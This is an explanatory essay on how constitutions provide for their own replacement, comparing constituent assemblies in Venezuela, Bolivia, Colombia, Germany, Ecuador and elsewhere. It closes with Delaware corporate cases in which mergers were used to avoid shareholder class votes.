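Defenders can also point out that Venezuelans elected a president who had promised an assembly, approved its convening, chose its members and ratified the constitution it wrote. No earlier Venezuelan constitution had gone to a referendum. The new one extended social and political rights and let voters recall a president in mid-term, a power they tried to use against Chávez in 2004. Meaningful votes continued under it for at least some years. In December 2007, voters rejected a set of constitutional changes that Chávez had proposed.

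These arguments make a good case for calling an assembly, but they do little to justify what it did in August and December. Anyone who relies on the will of the voters has to accept the rules they approved in April, which did not give the assembly original power. A blocked Congress might justify going around Congress to write a new constitution, but it does not justify suspending Congress before that constitution exists or appointing judges in a way the new text does not allow.

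Landau (2013) concludes in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* that the first task in making a constitution is to restrain unilateral power. The legal scholar Joshua Braver has debated this reading of the Venezuelan case with him, and Bolivia's contrasting experience helps to test it.

### Articles 347 to 349

The drafters of 1999 could have closed the route they had used, or regulated it. They gave it a place in the constitution but almost no rules. The Constitute Project's *Venezuela (Bolivarian Republic of) 1999 (rev. 2009)* contains three procedures for constitutional change:

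| | Amendment | Reform | Constituent assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Change articles without altering the fundamental structure | Replace provisions while keeping the fundamental principles | Transform the state and write a new constitution |
| Can the president and cabinet start it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote in the legislature | Only if the legislature proposed it | Two-thirds | None stated |
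| Referendum | Required | Required | None stated |

Article 347 gives the people the "original constituent power", which they may exercise by calling a constituent assembly. Article 348 lists who has the "initiative" to call one: the president in cabinet, two-thirds of the legislature, municipal councils by a two-thirds vote of their members, or 15% of registered voters. Article 349 forbids the president to object to the new constitution and forbids the existing authorities to obstruct the assembly "in any way". The three articles do not specify how voters should elect the assembly, how long it may sit, whether the old constitution binds it, or whether its text must go to a referendum.

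The most far-reaching change therefore has the fewest stated conditions. This matters little to a popular president, who can expect to win a referendum. For a president who has lost the support of both the legislature and the voters, the constituent assembly is the only one of the three routes that might still be open.

Macía Briedis, in *The Venezuelan Presidential Crisis*, a 2019 article for the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, calls this "self-negating constitutionalism". A constitution that recognises a power above itself cannot also lay down how people must use that power, so it provides no way to decide between two sides that each claim to act for the people. The Supreme Court had faced the same difficulty in January 1999, but the idea of an unlimited assembly was then an inference from its ruling. After December 1999, supporters of the idea could cite the text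 of the constitution.

### The assembly of 2017

In December 2015 the opposition won a two-thirds majority in Venezuela's legislature, now called the National Assembly. Under Article 348 it could have used this majority to start a constituent assembly of its own. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing majority appointed 13 judges to the Supreme Tribunal. The tribunal's Electoral Chamber then suspended the election of several deputies, and the opposition lost its two-thirds majority. During 2016 the tribunal's Constitutional Chamber struck down nearly every law the legislature passed. In September it ruled that all the legislature's acts would be void until it complied with the tribunal's decisions.

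In May 2017 President Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, called a constituent assembly without first holding a referendum, and he set the rules for electing its members. Some represented social sectors and others represented municipalities, which gave small rural municipalities far more weight than their population justified. Casal Hernández says the aim was to secure a majority in the assembly for a government that only a minority of voters supported. In two rulings, on 31 May and 12 June, the Constitutional Chamber upheld the decision not to hold a referendum.

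Whether the constitution required a referendum depends on whether the "initiative" includes the power to convene an assembly. Casal Hernández and many others argue that Article 348 lets the president propose an assembly but that under Article 347 only the people can call one. A reader commenting on Macía Briedis's article argued for this view that if the initiative were enough, 15% of voters could impose an assembly on the other 85%. It would also be strange for the constitution to require a referendum to amend one article but not to replace all of them.

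Macía Briedis grants that the critics' reading is reasonable but doubts that it settles the question. He argues that the people might equally express their will by electing the assembly's members, and that a truly original constituent power would not be bound by the constitution's wording. The second point follows fairly from the theory of constituent power, but it is weak as a reading of a legal text because it would make Article 348 pointless. The critics have the better interpretation, though the drafters could have prevented the dispute with one sentence requiring a referendum.

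The 1999 precedent also supported critics of the 2017 assembly. In a reply to Macía Briedis, Rolando Seijas-Bolinaga lists three differences between the two cases: Chávez had held a referendum under existing law, an independent court had overseen the early stages, and the first assembly had at least professed to respect the old constitution until a new one was ready. The first two points are sound, but the third gives the assembly too much credit, given the statute of August 1999. By 2017 the government had a court that would approve its plan, partly because of the appointments that began with the transitional decree.

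The new assembly took over legislative functions from the National Assembly and passed what it called constitutional laws. It worked with the Supreme Tribunal to strip opposition deputies of immunity so that courts could prosecute them. It also called and supervised the 2018 presidential election, which Maduro won and the opposition rejected as illegitimate. Landau's *Constitution-Making and Authoritarianism in Venezuela* (2018) borrows Marx's line about history repeating itself to call the first assembly a tragedy and the second a farce.

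The 1999 assembly replaced the constitution and pushed Congress aside in the process, whereas pushing the legislature aside seems to have been the main purpose of the 2017 assembly, which disbanded at the end of 2020 without producing a draft constitution. The 1999 constitution stayed formally in force throughout, but the legislature elected under it lost most of its powers to the new assembly, which that constitution forbade it to obstruct. Articles 347 to 349 were still in the Constitute Project's text in July 2026.

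## Bolivia, Colombia and Germany: constitutions with rules for their own replacement

Articles 347 to 349 of Venezuela's constitution are a replacement clause, a provision for replacing the whole constitution. Other countries have tried to write such clauses so that a president cannot use them alone. Bolivia replaced its constitution under one between 2006 and 2009. Colombia has had one since 1991 but has never used it. Germany's is a single sentence, and lawyers still disagree about whether it gets around the country's eternity clause.

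### Bolivia: a clause adopted before Morales

Bolivia's 1967 constitution allowed reform only in two stages. Landau (2018) explains in *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* that a two-thirds vote first had to declare a reform necessary, and a second two-thirds vote had to pass it in the next constitutional period. Congress declared a set of reforms necessary in 2002. In October 2003, mass protests over gas exports drove President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada from office, and his successor, Carlos Mesa, promised a constituent assembly. Congress amended the constitution to provide for one in February 2004, relying on the 2002 declaration, which had not mentioned an assembly.

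This was legally doubtful, and opponents challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal. The judges held that they had no jurisdiction over the case. After that, the main parties treated the clause as part of the constitution.

Under the new Article 232, only a constituent assembly could carry out a "total reform", and Congress could call one only by a law passed by two-thirds of the members present. Evo Morales, the leader of the coca growers' unions and of the Movement for Socialism (MAS), became president in January 2006 without two-thirds of the votes in Congress. He therefore had to negotiate the assembly's rules with his opponents, whereas Chávez had written his own.

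The resulting law of March 2006 prevented any one list from controlling the assembly. Each of 70 local constituencies elected three of the 255 members, two from the leading list and one from the runner-up. Each of the nine departments, Bolivia's regions, elected five more, two of them from the leading list. A party that came first everywhere would thus win 140 + 18 = 158 seats, or 62%. The law also required a two-thirds vote to approve the new constitution, which meant 170 votes if everyone attended. In the election of July 2006 the MAS won about 51% of the vote and 137 seats, or 54%, a far smaller seat bonus than Chávez's coalition had received.

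### Where the two-thirds rule bent

The assembly opened in Sucre in August 2006 and spent its first six months arguing about procedure. The MAS majority declared the assembly "original", the word Chávez's supporters had used. It also wanted to approve individual articles by an absolute majority and keep the two-thirds vote only for the final text. The opposition responded with hunger strikes and large demonstrations. In February 2007 the two sides agreed that an absolute majority could approve the draft as a whole at its first reading, but that each article would then need two-thirds. Articles that fell short would go to the voters.

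This compromise left a weakness in the law, which required a two-thirds vote of only the members *present*. The government needed 170 votes if all 255 members attended, but only 86 if 128 did, just over half. An opposition that walked out in protest therefore reduced the number of votes the government needed.

This mattered in November 2007, when a dispute over moving the seat of government to Sucre had made the city too dangerous for the assembly to meet there. The leadership moved the session to a military compound outside the city. Most of the opposition stayed away, and the members present approved the draft at first reading while police fought protesters in the streets. At least three people died. The assembly then moved to Oruro, a city friendlier to the government, and approved the articles in detail overnight on 8–9 December, with 110 votes sufficient because 164 members attended.

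The government could say that it had met the two-thirds requirement, but the opposition had good reason to call the vote invalid. Opposition members had little chance to attend safely, and an overnight session left almost no time to debate more than 400 articles.

### Why the opposition still won changes

A draft constitution still needed a referendum, and only Congress could call one. The MAS held 12 of the 27 Senate seats. In February 2008 a pro-government crowd kept opposition legislators out of the building while Congress set a date for the vote, but the National Electoral Court suspended the referendum. In August Morales tried to call it by decree, and the court refused again, saying that calling a referendum required a law.

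Meanwhile, four eastern departments had held their own votes on autonomy, and in September fighting in the department of Pando killed more than a dozen people. Morales had won 67% of the vote in a recall referendum that August, but he could not hold a referendum on the constitution without the Senate. In October, government and opposition legislators renegotiated more than 100 articles, and Congress passed the revised text with a two-thirds majority.

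The opposition won several changes. A new limit on the size of landholdings would apply only to future purchases, which protected existing estates in the east. The departments got wider powers. Morales also accepted that his current term would count towards the new limit of two consecutive terms, so he could stand only once more. Voters approved the constitution in January 2009 with 61% of the vote.

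Congress had no clear authority to make these changes, since the 2004 clause reserved total reform to the assembly. The government had already broken the rules to pass a draft without its opponents, and both sides then broke them together to repair it. But the government could not complete the process alone, because the Senate and the electoral court were still in place. The law that called the assembly had given it only the task of writing a constitution, and unlike the Venezuelan assembly, it never closed Congress.

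The concession on term limits lasted four years. In 2013 a new Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Morales could run again in 2014, reasoning that the assembly had founded a new state and that his first term belonged to the old one. Under the constitution's transitional provisions, however, that term did count. Voters narrowly refused to lift the limit in a 2016 referendum, but the tribunal set the limit aside altogether in 2017. The opposition had won a good text in 2008, but the court that was supposed to apply it later sided with Morales.

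### Colombia: judges close the route and then reopen it

Colombia adopted its replacement clause after its judges had ruled out any lawful replacement. Under the constitution of 1886, as voters had revised it in 1957, only Congress could amend the text. The Supreme Court enforced this rule strictly. It also held, as Landau recounts, that Congress could not use its amending power to add another way of changing the constitution, such as a constituent assembly. In 1978, for example, the court struck down an amendment that would have created an assembly with a limited agenda.

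By the late 1980s, drug traffickers and guerrillas in Colombia were killing judges, ministers and presidential candidates, and reforms kept failing in Congress. Braver (2018), in *Putting “Abusive Constitutionalism” and Populism in Perspective*, counts five failed attempts at radical change by amendment. In March 1990 a student movement asked voters to put an extra, unofficial paper calling for an assembly in the ballot box. President Virgilio Barco then used emergency powers to order officials to count votes on the question in May's presidential election. The Supreme Court let the decree stand, and nearly nine in ten of those who voted on the question said yes.

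The new president, César Gaviria, agreed with the main parties on a list of topics for the assembly and issued a decree to convene it. In October 1990 the court upheld the decree by a narrow majority but struck out the list, reasoning that nobody could limit the people's constituent power. Twelve years earlier, the court had forbidden even a limited assembly.

The Colombian assembly used its freedom much as Venezuela's later did. It cut short the term of the sitting Congress and put its constitution into force in July 1991 without a referendum. The main difference was that no party had a majority in the Colombian assembly, which voters had elected by proportional representation in one national constituency. The second-largest group came from the M-19, a guerrilla movement that had just laid down its arms, according to LatinNews' *Petro starts new row with Congress*. The assembly faced no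 legal limits, but because no party controlled it, its members had to bargain over every contested article.

Landau accepts that constituent power was probably the only way out of Colombia's crisis. He blames the old court's rulings for this, because there was a broad consensus for a new constitution that might have worked through a lawful process if the judges had allowed one. Rhode Island's veto under the Articles of Confederation had a similar effect.

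### Article 376 and the doctrine of substitution

Article 376 of Colombia's 1991 constitution provides a way to replace it. A majority of the members of each chamber of Congress can pass a law asking voters whether to convene an assembly. The law must set the assembly's powers, composition and term. The Constitutional Court checks the procedure before the question goes to voters, and the proposal passes only if at least a third of all registered voters vote yes. Citizens then choose the assembly's members in a separate election, and Congress may not amend the constitution while the assembly is working.

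The one-third rule prevents a small turnout from deciding the matter. The threshold is not very high, however, and Chávez's April 1999 referendum might have met it. The requirement that Congress pass a law would have been a bigger obstacle for him.

Ordinary amendments are easier to pass. Dixon and Landau point out that Colombia's Congress can approve them with a simple majority in a first round and an absolute majority in a second. That was fairly difficult in the divided Congress of the early 1990s but became very easy under President Álvaro Uribe, who was popular, had a large coalition and wanted to stay in office longer than the constitution allowed.

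The Constitutional Court responded with a doctrine that is not explicit in the constitution's text. The constitution lets the court review amendments "only for errors of procedure". In a 2003 ruling, C-551/03, the judges reasoned that a procedure is defective if the body using it lacks the power to make the change. They held that Congress can reform the constitution but cannot replace it with a different one. An amendment that replaces a defining principle is therefore void even if Congress has followed every step, and only a constituent assembly can make that change. Under this doctrine, the court allowed Uribe a second term but in 2010 stopped a referendum on a third.

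The doctrine guards against a legislature replacing the constitution through amendments without announcing that it is doing so. But it leaves judges to decide which principles define the constitution. Dixon and Landau call such doctrines a second-best response, preferable only where drafters have failed to protect the constitution's core in the text. Few courts are bold enough to invent such a doctrine. In 2011, Hungary's Constitutional Court declined to strike down amendments that cut its own jurisdiction, partly because the constitution had no eternity clause or other tier of specially protected provisions.

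Dixon and Landau also warn that reserving too many changes for an assembly will encourage people to call one. They would prefer an intermediate tier for changes, harder than ordinary amendment but short of replacement. Judges cannot easily create such a tier, because a court that infers an unwritten limit from a constitution can hardly also infer a specific threshold, such as 75%.

### The campaign for a Colombian assembly, 2025–2026

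Gustavo Petro, a co-founder of the party that the M-19 formed after disarming, became president in 2022. In June 2025, during a dispute with Congress over labour reform, he announced he would seek a vote on a constituent assembly. Five days later he said he did not want a new constitution and that the country should apply the one it had, LatinNews reported. But the project continued, and at a rally on 1 May 2026 he promised to lead the campaign himself after leaving office in August, according to ColombiaOne's *Colombia's May 1* (2026).

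The campaign became a liability for Iván Cepeda, the candidate of Petro's coalition. On 4 June, 17 days before the presidential runoff, the committee promoting the assembly stopped collecting signatures and withdrew the project (MercoPress, *Petro drops constituent assembly bid 17 days before Colombia's presidential runoff*, 2026). Cepeda had earlier said he would support an assembly if it had wide public backing, but that same day he promised to seek consensus on reforms instead. Reuters' *Appealing to centrists, Colombia leftist Cepeda backs away* (2026) explains the shift as an attempt to win centrist voters. Cepeda lost the runoff to Abelardo de la Espriella by nearly 251,000 votes, about one percentage point (Sentinel Colorado, 2026).

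Article 376 was never formally tested in this episode because Petro did not get a law through Congress. Its main effect was probably to keep the question open until an election took place.

Some members of Colombia's Congress want to make it harder to convene a constituent assembly, which now takes the votes of half plus one of Congress. Semana's *Congresistas respaldan idea de elevar las mayorías que se necesitan* (2026) reports that members from several parties backed a constitutional amendment to raise that threshold at a meeting on 24 November 2026. A movement called Protejamos la Constitución ("Let's protect the constitution") had invited them, and those attending included a senator from the right-wing Centro Democrático and a representative from Petro's own Pacto Histórico. Two days later Petro called the proposal a "coup d'état", according to El País's *Petro cuestiona reforma para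 convocar una Constituyente y pide retirar propuesta ciudadana* (2026).

The amendment would protect less than its supporters may hope unless it also made the new threshold harder to amend. If Congress raised the threshold in Article 376 to two-thirds but left the ordinary amendment rule alone, a later majority that wanted an assembly but had only 55% of the seats could first amend the article back to half plus one and then use it. Going too far is also risky, as the period before 1990 showed, when court rulings left Colombians with no usable route at all.

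### Germany: an eternity clause beside an exit

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has the best-known eternity clause. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from abolishing democracy by legal means, as the Nazis had largely done.

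The same drafters expected the Basic Law to be temporary because Germany was divided. Its last provision, Article 146, said that it would cease to apply on the day a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" took effect. At reunification in 1990, the East German states joined the existing federation instead, and Germany wrote no new constitution. Parliament still kept Article 146 and added words recording that unity had been achieved.

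Lawyers have read the two articles together in at least three ways:

- Article 146 has served its purpose. Reunification turned the Basic Law into the permanent constitution, and only the amendment procedure can now change it.
- Germans may adopt a new constitution, but it must respect the principles in Article 79(3). Parliament adopted the present wording of Article 146 by amendment in 1990, and an amendment cannot authorise what Article 79(3) forbids amendments to do.
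- Germans may adopt any constitution they like. Article 79(3) refers only to amendments of the Basic Law, and under Article 146 the entire Basic Law lapses, including Article 79(3).

The wording favours the third reading, and the purpose of the eternity clause favours the second. The reading that Article 146 no longer applies has the least support in the text, since Parliament is unlikely to have updated a provision it thought obsolete. In its 2009 decision on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court treated Article 146 as still usable. It held that Germany could join a European federal state only if the people decided to under that article. It expressly left open whether the principles in Article 79(3) would bind the people in that decision.

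The open question matters more because Article 146 does not state who may write a new constitution, what majority must approve it or whether a referendum is required. If the third reading is right and an ordinary law could organise the vote, simple majorities in parliament and at the polls could abolish principles that no supermajority can amend. Germany's record suggests that the risk is small at present, but Article 79(3) was written to protect those principles in worse times.

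Honduras faced this ambiguity during a crisis. Its 1982 constitution made the ban on presidential re-election unamendable, and any official who tried to change the ban would lose office. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding poll on writing a new constitution. His opponents argued that he wanted to remove the ban, though he never said so, while his allies replied that a democracy must have some way to make fundamental changes. The army removed him. Dixon and Landau suggest that the eternity clause added to the frustration on both sides because it offered no procedure they could agree on. In 2015 the Honduran Supreme Court set the ban aside, even though the constitution had made it unamendable.

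Nicaragua's Supreme Court had already done something similar. President Daniel Ortega failed to get an amendment on term limits through the legislature in 2009, so he asked the court to hold the limit unconstitutional. Judges his party had appointed agreed, in a night session to which three of their colleagues had not been invited. The Bolivian and Nicaraguan cases show that a friendly court can remove a rule without the constitution being amended or replaced.

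The replacement clauses of these countries differ widely in what they require. Ecuador's, from its constitution of 2008, is included here because a president tried to use it in 2025:

| | Who can start the process | Referendum on convening an assembly | Vote in the assembly | Referendum on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, Article 411 (2009) | President, a majority of the legislature, or 20% of voters | Required | Two-thirds of those present | Required |
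| Colombia, Article 376 (1991) | A majority of both chambers | Required, with yes votes from a third of the register | Left to the assembly | None stated |
| Ecuador, Article 444 (2008) | President, two-thirds of the legislature, or 12% of voters | Required | None stated | Required |
| Germany, Article 146 (1990 wording) | Not stated | None stated | No assembly mentioned | "Freely adopted by the German people" |

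Bolivia's drafters kept the two-thirds rule in their new clause and, despite what had happened in Oruro, still counted only the members present.

### Three views of replacement

Landau and Dixon want constitutions to treat replacement as the top tier of constitutional change, with its own demanding procedure. Landau's reason is that rules both sides have accepted in advance may force a president to bargain; he does not think legal continuity is valuable in itself. On his reading, Chávez in Venezuela and Rafael Correa in Ecuador invoked constituent power to control a process that might have happened anyway under fairer rules, not to escape a blockage. He also warns against bad replacement clauses, such as the one that let Maduro convene an assembly alone.

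Bolivia partly supports this view. Landau concedes that political leaders there bent and even broke the rules, but thinks it plausible that the rules kept Morales from writing a constitution unilaterally. The events of 2008 support his judgment, but they also suggest that the clause was not enough on its own. Morales negotiated because he could not get past the Senate and the electoral court, and because the eastern departments could make much of the country ungovernable. A two-thirds rule would have constrained him far less if the assembly had already dissolved Congress.

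Braver replies that legal caution would have left unjust societies as they were. He argues that landowners in Bolivia, drug cartels in Colombia and oil barons in Venezuela controlled the legislatures and stood to lose from reform. In his view, only an elected assembly had the legitimacy to write a new constitution, even if convening one was illegal. He would still limit such an assembly, above all by including the opposition, and he wants a theory of "the people" that would justify those limits to the people's own leaders. He disagrees with Landau, whose 2013 article described Bolivia as close to constitutional breakdown. Braver accepts the conflict there as part of a successful reform, since Indigenous and peasant movements won a constitution with reasonable checks and balances after centuries of exclusion.

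Braver is right that Bolivia's Congress would probably not have opened the process without the protests of 2000 to 2005. The clause providing for an assembly also has a doubtful origin. Braver regards the 2004 amendment that added it as illegal because Congress had not mentioned an assembly in 2002, so he counts Bolivia as an example of extraordinary change that reused existing institutions. Landau replies that even a defective attempt to write an assembly into the constitution differs from a claim to stand above it. The distinction is sound, because the defective clause gave the opposition rules to appeal to. Much of what Braver admires in the outcome also came from concessions that the government made only when Congress could block it. By the time he gave his verdict in 2018, the Bolivian tribunal had already removed the term limit.

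Verdugo would abandon the theory of constituent power. Its defenders say that an assembly should be inclusive and respect democratic principles. He replies that countries usually write constitutions in a crisis, when those conditions are unlikely, and that if the conditions do hold, people can agree on change without claiming an unlimited power. He also rejects the idea that leaders such as Morales and Chávez misused the theory, because its standard version describes an unlimited power exercised by a leader who speaks for the people.

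Bolivia fits Verdugo's argument well. The constitution already provided for an assembly, so Morales did not need the theory of constituent power to call one. The MAS used the theory to claim that the assembly was "original", and in 2013 the tribunal drew on the same idea when it reasoned that the state was newly founded, which freed Morales from a limit his party had accepted. Colombia is harder for Verdugo to explain. After the judges had closed every lawful route, constituent power gave them a way to reverse themselves. Arguably, they could have overruled their earlier decisions instead and allowed Congress to create an assembly with an agreed agenda, but that would have been slower and would have depended on a Congress that had failed five times. Braver adds the practical objection that the idea has been part of politics in these countries for almost 200 years, and that a scholarly consensus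 against it would not make politicians stop using it.

Landau and Dixon have the better case on the Bolivian evidence, provided that the clause keeps other institutions in place while the assembly sits. Their approach only works if someone writes the clause before it is needed, and Bolivia wrote its clause two years before it was needed.

### Do rigid constitutions die sooner?

The main statistical study of how long constitutions last is *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. They compiled data on national constitutions since 1789 and found an average lifespan of 19 years. According to Dixon and Landau's summary of the study, constitutions that were moderately difficult to amend were less likely to be replaced than very flexible or very rigid ones.

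That would be direct evidence that a high bar to amendment pushes leaders to replace constitutions, if the difficulty of amendment could be measured reliably. Ginsburg and Melton themselves later cast doubt on such measurements. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they found that formal rules explain little of how often countries amend their constitutions. A country's past habit of amending, or "amendment culture", appeared to matter more. Colombia shows why a difficulty score based on a constitution's text can mislead, since the same majorities were hard to assemble in 1992 and easy in 2005.

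The link between rigid rules and replacement may also reflect bitter political divisions, which can lead parties that distrust one another to choose rigid rules and later to replace the constitution. Elkins and his co-authors found that most provisions survive into the next constitution, so a count of replacements overstates how often entrenched rules disappear. The curve they found is consistent with the cases, but a drafter cannot use it to work out which threshold is too high. Dixon and Landau add that nobody had yet measured how amendment rules affect changes to the democratic core, as opposed to amendments in general.

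### Who enforces the limits: Chile and Ecuador

A replacement clause can work only if somebody makes the assembly obey it. In *Constraining Constitution-Making*, Chilton, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2024) studied this in Chile, where parties had agreed in 2019 on a procedure for writing a new constitution and added it to the old one. They distinguish substantive limits on what a new constitution may contain, procedural limits on how an assembly decides, and institutional limits imposed by other bodies. In a survey experiment they ran before Chileans voted on the draft in September 2022, most respondents supported limits on the drafters in the abstract. Most also supported a proposal to nationalise mines, even though it violated those limits.

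This suggests that voters will not reliably punish an assembly for exceeding its mandate if they like what it is doing. The researchers' fieldwork indicated that political parties had instead restrained drafters who wanted to ignore the limits. An experiment on one policy in one country cannot settle the matter, and people interviewed about a process they took part in may present themselves too favourably. But the finding is consistent with events in Bolivia, where organised parties in the Senate did more to defend the two-thirds rule than the public did. It is discouraging for countries whose traditional parties have collapsed, as Venezuela's had by 1999.

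Voters can still stop a replacement. Chileans rejected the draft of 2022 by 62% to 38%, and in November 2025 Ecuadorians voted against even convening an assembly. President Daniel Noboa, who had won re-election that April, wanted to replace the constitution written under Correa. He first tried to call the vote without the Constitutional Court's prior review, but the court suspended his decree. He then submitted the question to the court, which allowed it to go ahead.

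On 16 November voters rejected all four of Noboa's questions. International IDEA's *Ecuadorians vote ‘no’ in referendum and popular consultation* (2025) reports that 60.8% voted against allowing foreign military bases, 58.3% against ending public funding for parties and 53.7% against shrinking the legislature from 151 members to 73. The proposal for an assembly to replace the whole constitution did worse than any of these specific changes, with nearly 62% against, according to Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s Voters Protect Rights of Nature, Reject Proposal to Rewrite Constitution*. Martínez-Moscoso's *The People’s Verdict* (2025) describes the defeat as coming amid conflict between Noboa and the Constitutional Court, disputes over security and fears for fundamental rights.

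Under Venezuela's rules, as its court read them in 2017, Noboa could have convened his assembly without a referendum. Ecuador's referendum requirement prevented that, but how well it restrains a president depends on the president's popularity at the time. In April 2007, more than 80% of Ecuadorian voters approved Correa's assembly, which went on to push aside the elected Congress. Sotomayor Valarezo (2025), in *The People Said “NO”*, argues that constitutional reforms are less likely to serve one leader's agenda when they come from agreement among political groups with different bases of support. Ecuador's clause does not require such agreement if the president starts the process, so a popular president could still convene an assembly without any votes from the opposition.

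## Delaware companies: avoiding a shareholder vote by merging or moving to another state

Delaware is the legal home of many large American companies, and its judges have been deciding for decades whether a company violates its charter by merging or moving its legal home elsewhere. They generally read a rule against amendment as covering only amendment, so if a charter protects a right from amendment but doesn't mention mergers, the company can usually remove that right by merging.

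### What an amendment cannot do and a merger can

Most of the cases concern preferred stock. Its holders are paid before the common shareholders when the company issues dividends and when it winds up. The amount they receive first in a winding-up is their liquidation preference. The charter sets out these rights, but preferred holders often have few votes to defend them. They rely instead on a class vote, in which only their class votes, so the common shareholders cannot outvote them.

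Section 242 of Delaware's company statute gives every class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would change that class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. Section 251, which governs mergers, requires only a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. It provides no class vote, even though a merger can turn preferred shares into cash or other securities and replace the charter.

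In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a charter amendment that cancelled dividends a company already owed to its preferred shareholders, but in 1940 it let another company cancel such dividends through a merger. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti recounts both cases in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024). The principle behind the 1940 decision is independent legal significance, meaning that a step that is valid under one section of the statute need not meet the conditions of another, even if both lead to the same result. The legislature never adopted proposals to overrule that decision.

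Judges defend the doctrine mainly on practical grounds. A company exists, and its shareholders are not liable for its debts, only because somebody completed formal steps, so company law already depends heavily on form. People planning a deal also need to know in advance which votes it requires. If courts asked whether a merger had much the same effect as an amendment, planners could not know until a lawsuit ended.

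### Warner v. Chris-Craft (1989)

Chris-Craft Industries, through its subsidiary BHC, owned all 15.2 million shares of Warner Communications' Series B preferred stock. In July 1989 Time Incorporated bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share. To complete the takeover, Time planned to merge one of its subsidiaries into Warner. The merger would cancel BHC's shares and give BHC a new Time preferred stock instead.

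BHC claimed a veto under two clauses, each requiring the consent of two-thirds of the preferred holders concerned. One covered amending, altering or repealing any charter provision in a way that harmed the Series B. The other covered any step that would "alter or change" the rights of the preferred stock to its holders' detriment. For the purposes of the case, Warner accepted that the exchange of shares would harm BHC.

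BHC still lost in *Warner Communications Inc. v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1989). Chancellor Allen agreed that the merger would lead to an amendment of Warner's charter, but he reasoned that the harm to BHC would come from the exchange of its shares, which section 251 authorised. The later amendment would only delete from the charter a class of stock that no longer existed. Since the amendment itself would harm no one, the clause on harmful amendments did not apply.

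The other clause used the wider words "alter or change", but Allen gave two reasons for not extending them to mergers. First, the wording closely matched section 242, which specialists knew did not cover mergers, so expert drafters who wanted a vote on mergers would hardly have copied it. Second, Warner's charter dealt with mergers elsewhere. It gave the Series B a vote if a merger would leave it ranking below other shares of the new company, but this merger did not trigger that vote because the Time stock on offer ranked at the top.

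Allen admitted that, on his reading, the "alter or change" clause added almost nothing to the other clause. His argument about expert drafters is also weaker than it looks, because the parties agreed that nobody had negotiated the clause for this deal. It came from earlier issues of Warner preferred stock. The provision on ranking is better evidence, since it shows that the drafters had thought about mergers and chosen a narrow protection.

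The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision. In 1992 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, applied it to a clause about changes made by amendment "or otherwise". The court held that "or otherwise" did not cover mergers because the clause never mentioned mergers.

### Elliott Associates v. Avatex (1998)

Avatex Corporation was in poor financial health, and its preferred shareholders alleged that all its remaining value belonged to them. On 13 April 1998 Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava. The next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then change its name to Avatex. The preferred shareholders would receive about 73% of the new company's common stock, and the old common shareholders about 27%. If the preferred shareholders were right, the merger would transfer more than a quarter of the company's value to common shareholders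 whose shares were worth nothing.

The plan had no class vote. The Court of Chancery approved this, reasoning as in Warner that the harm would come from the exchange of shares. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because of six words in the charter. Chief Justice Veasey's opinion in *Elliott Associates, L.P. v. Avatex Corp.* (1998) turns on the difference between the two companies' clauses:

| | Warner, Series B | Avatex, First Series |
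|---|---|---|
| What needs the holders' consent | To "amend, alter or repeal" any provision of the charter or bylaws | The "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", of any provision of the charter |
| Harm required | An adverse effect on the class's rights or holders | A material and adverse effect on the class's rights or holders |
| Consent required | Two-thirds of the class | Two-thirds of the class |
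| What the company planned | A merger turning the shares into Time preferred stock | A merger turning the shares into common stock of a shell company |
| Did the class get a vote? | No | Yes |

Avatex argued that the extra words covered only a merger in which Avatex itself survived with an amended charter. Veasey replied that this could not explain the word "consolidation", because a consolidation combines two companies into a new one and neither survives with a charter to amend. The drafters must therefore have meant the clause to apply when Avatex's charter disappeared. The merger into Xetava would make that charter a legal nullity, which amounted to a repeal.

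The charter's wording did not give the First Series a vote on every merger. Its holders would have had no veto if they had received cash or an equivalent preferred stock in the new company. The same charter gave other preferred stock narrower or broader voting rights. The Series A had a vote only if the company sought to "amend, alter, repeal or waive" a provision, so it had no say in the merger. The Second Series, of which no shares were outstanding, would have had a vote on almost any merger.

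The clause took effect in March 1983, more than six years before Warner made it important, so its drafters were not reacting to that case. Lawyers had known of the danger since at least 1954, when an article by Richard Buxbaum, which Veasey cites, described companies altering preferred shareholders' rights by merging with a "paper subsidiary". Even so, the wording was not reliable before 1998. In 1997, a federal court in California applying Delaware law gave a nearly identical clause no effect on a merger. Veasey wrote that the court had misapplied Warner.

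He ended with instructions for future drafters. A clause that mentions only amendment, alteration or repeal gives the protected class no vote on a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives the class a vote if the merger removes the protected provision and harms the class. A clause can also require a vote on any merger. OpenAI's charter uses the Avatex wording.

### Supermajorities and the lesson that drafters missed

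The doctrine also applies beyond preferred stock. In 1999 the delivery company UPS reorganised so that a new parent company, with a new charter, owned the old one. The old charter required a supermajority of all the stock to amend or delete a right of first refusal. The Court of Chancery held that this requirement did not apply, and would not have applied even if the merger had deleted the right from the surviving company's charter, because the old charter lacked the Avatex words.

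The venture capital firm Benchmark learned the same lesson at greater expense. In 2000 it invested $25 million in Juniper Financial, a credit card company, in return for preferred stock. The next year the Canadian bank CIBC invested $145 million, took control and received preferred stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC would provide it. Juniper first considered amending its charter to create another senior class of stock. When it realised that the junior holders could block this, it decided to merge a new subsidiary into itself and rewrite the charter as part of the merger.

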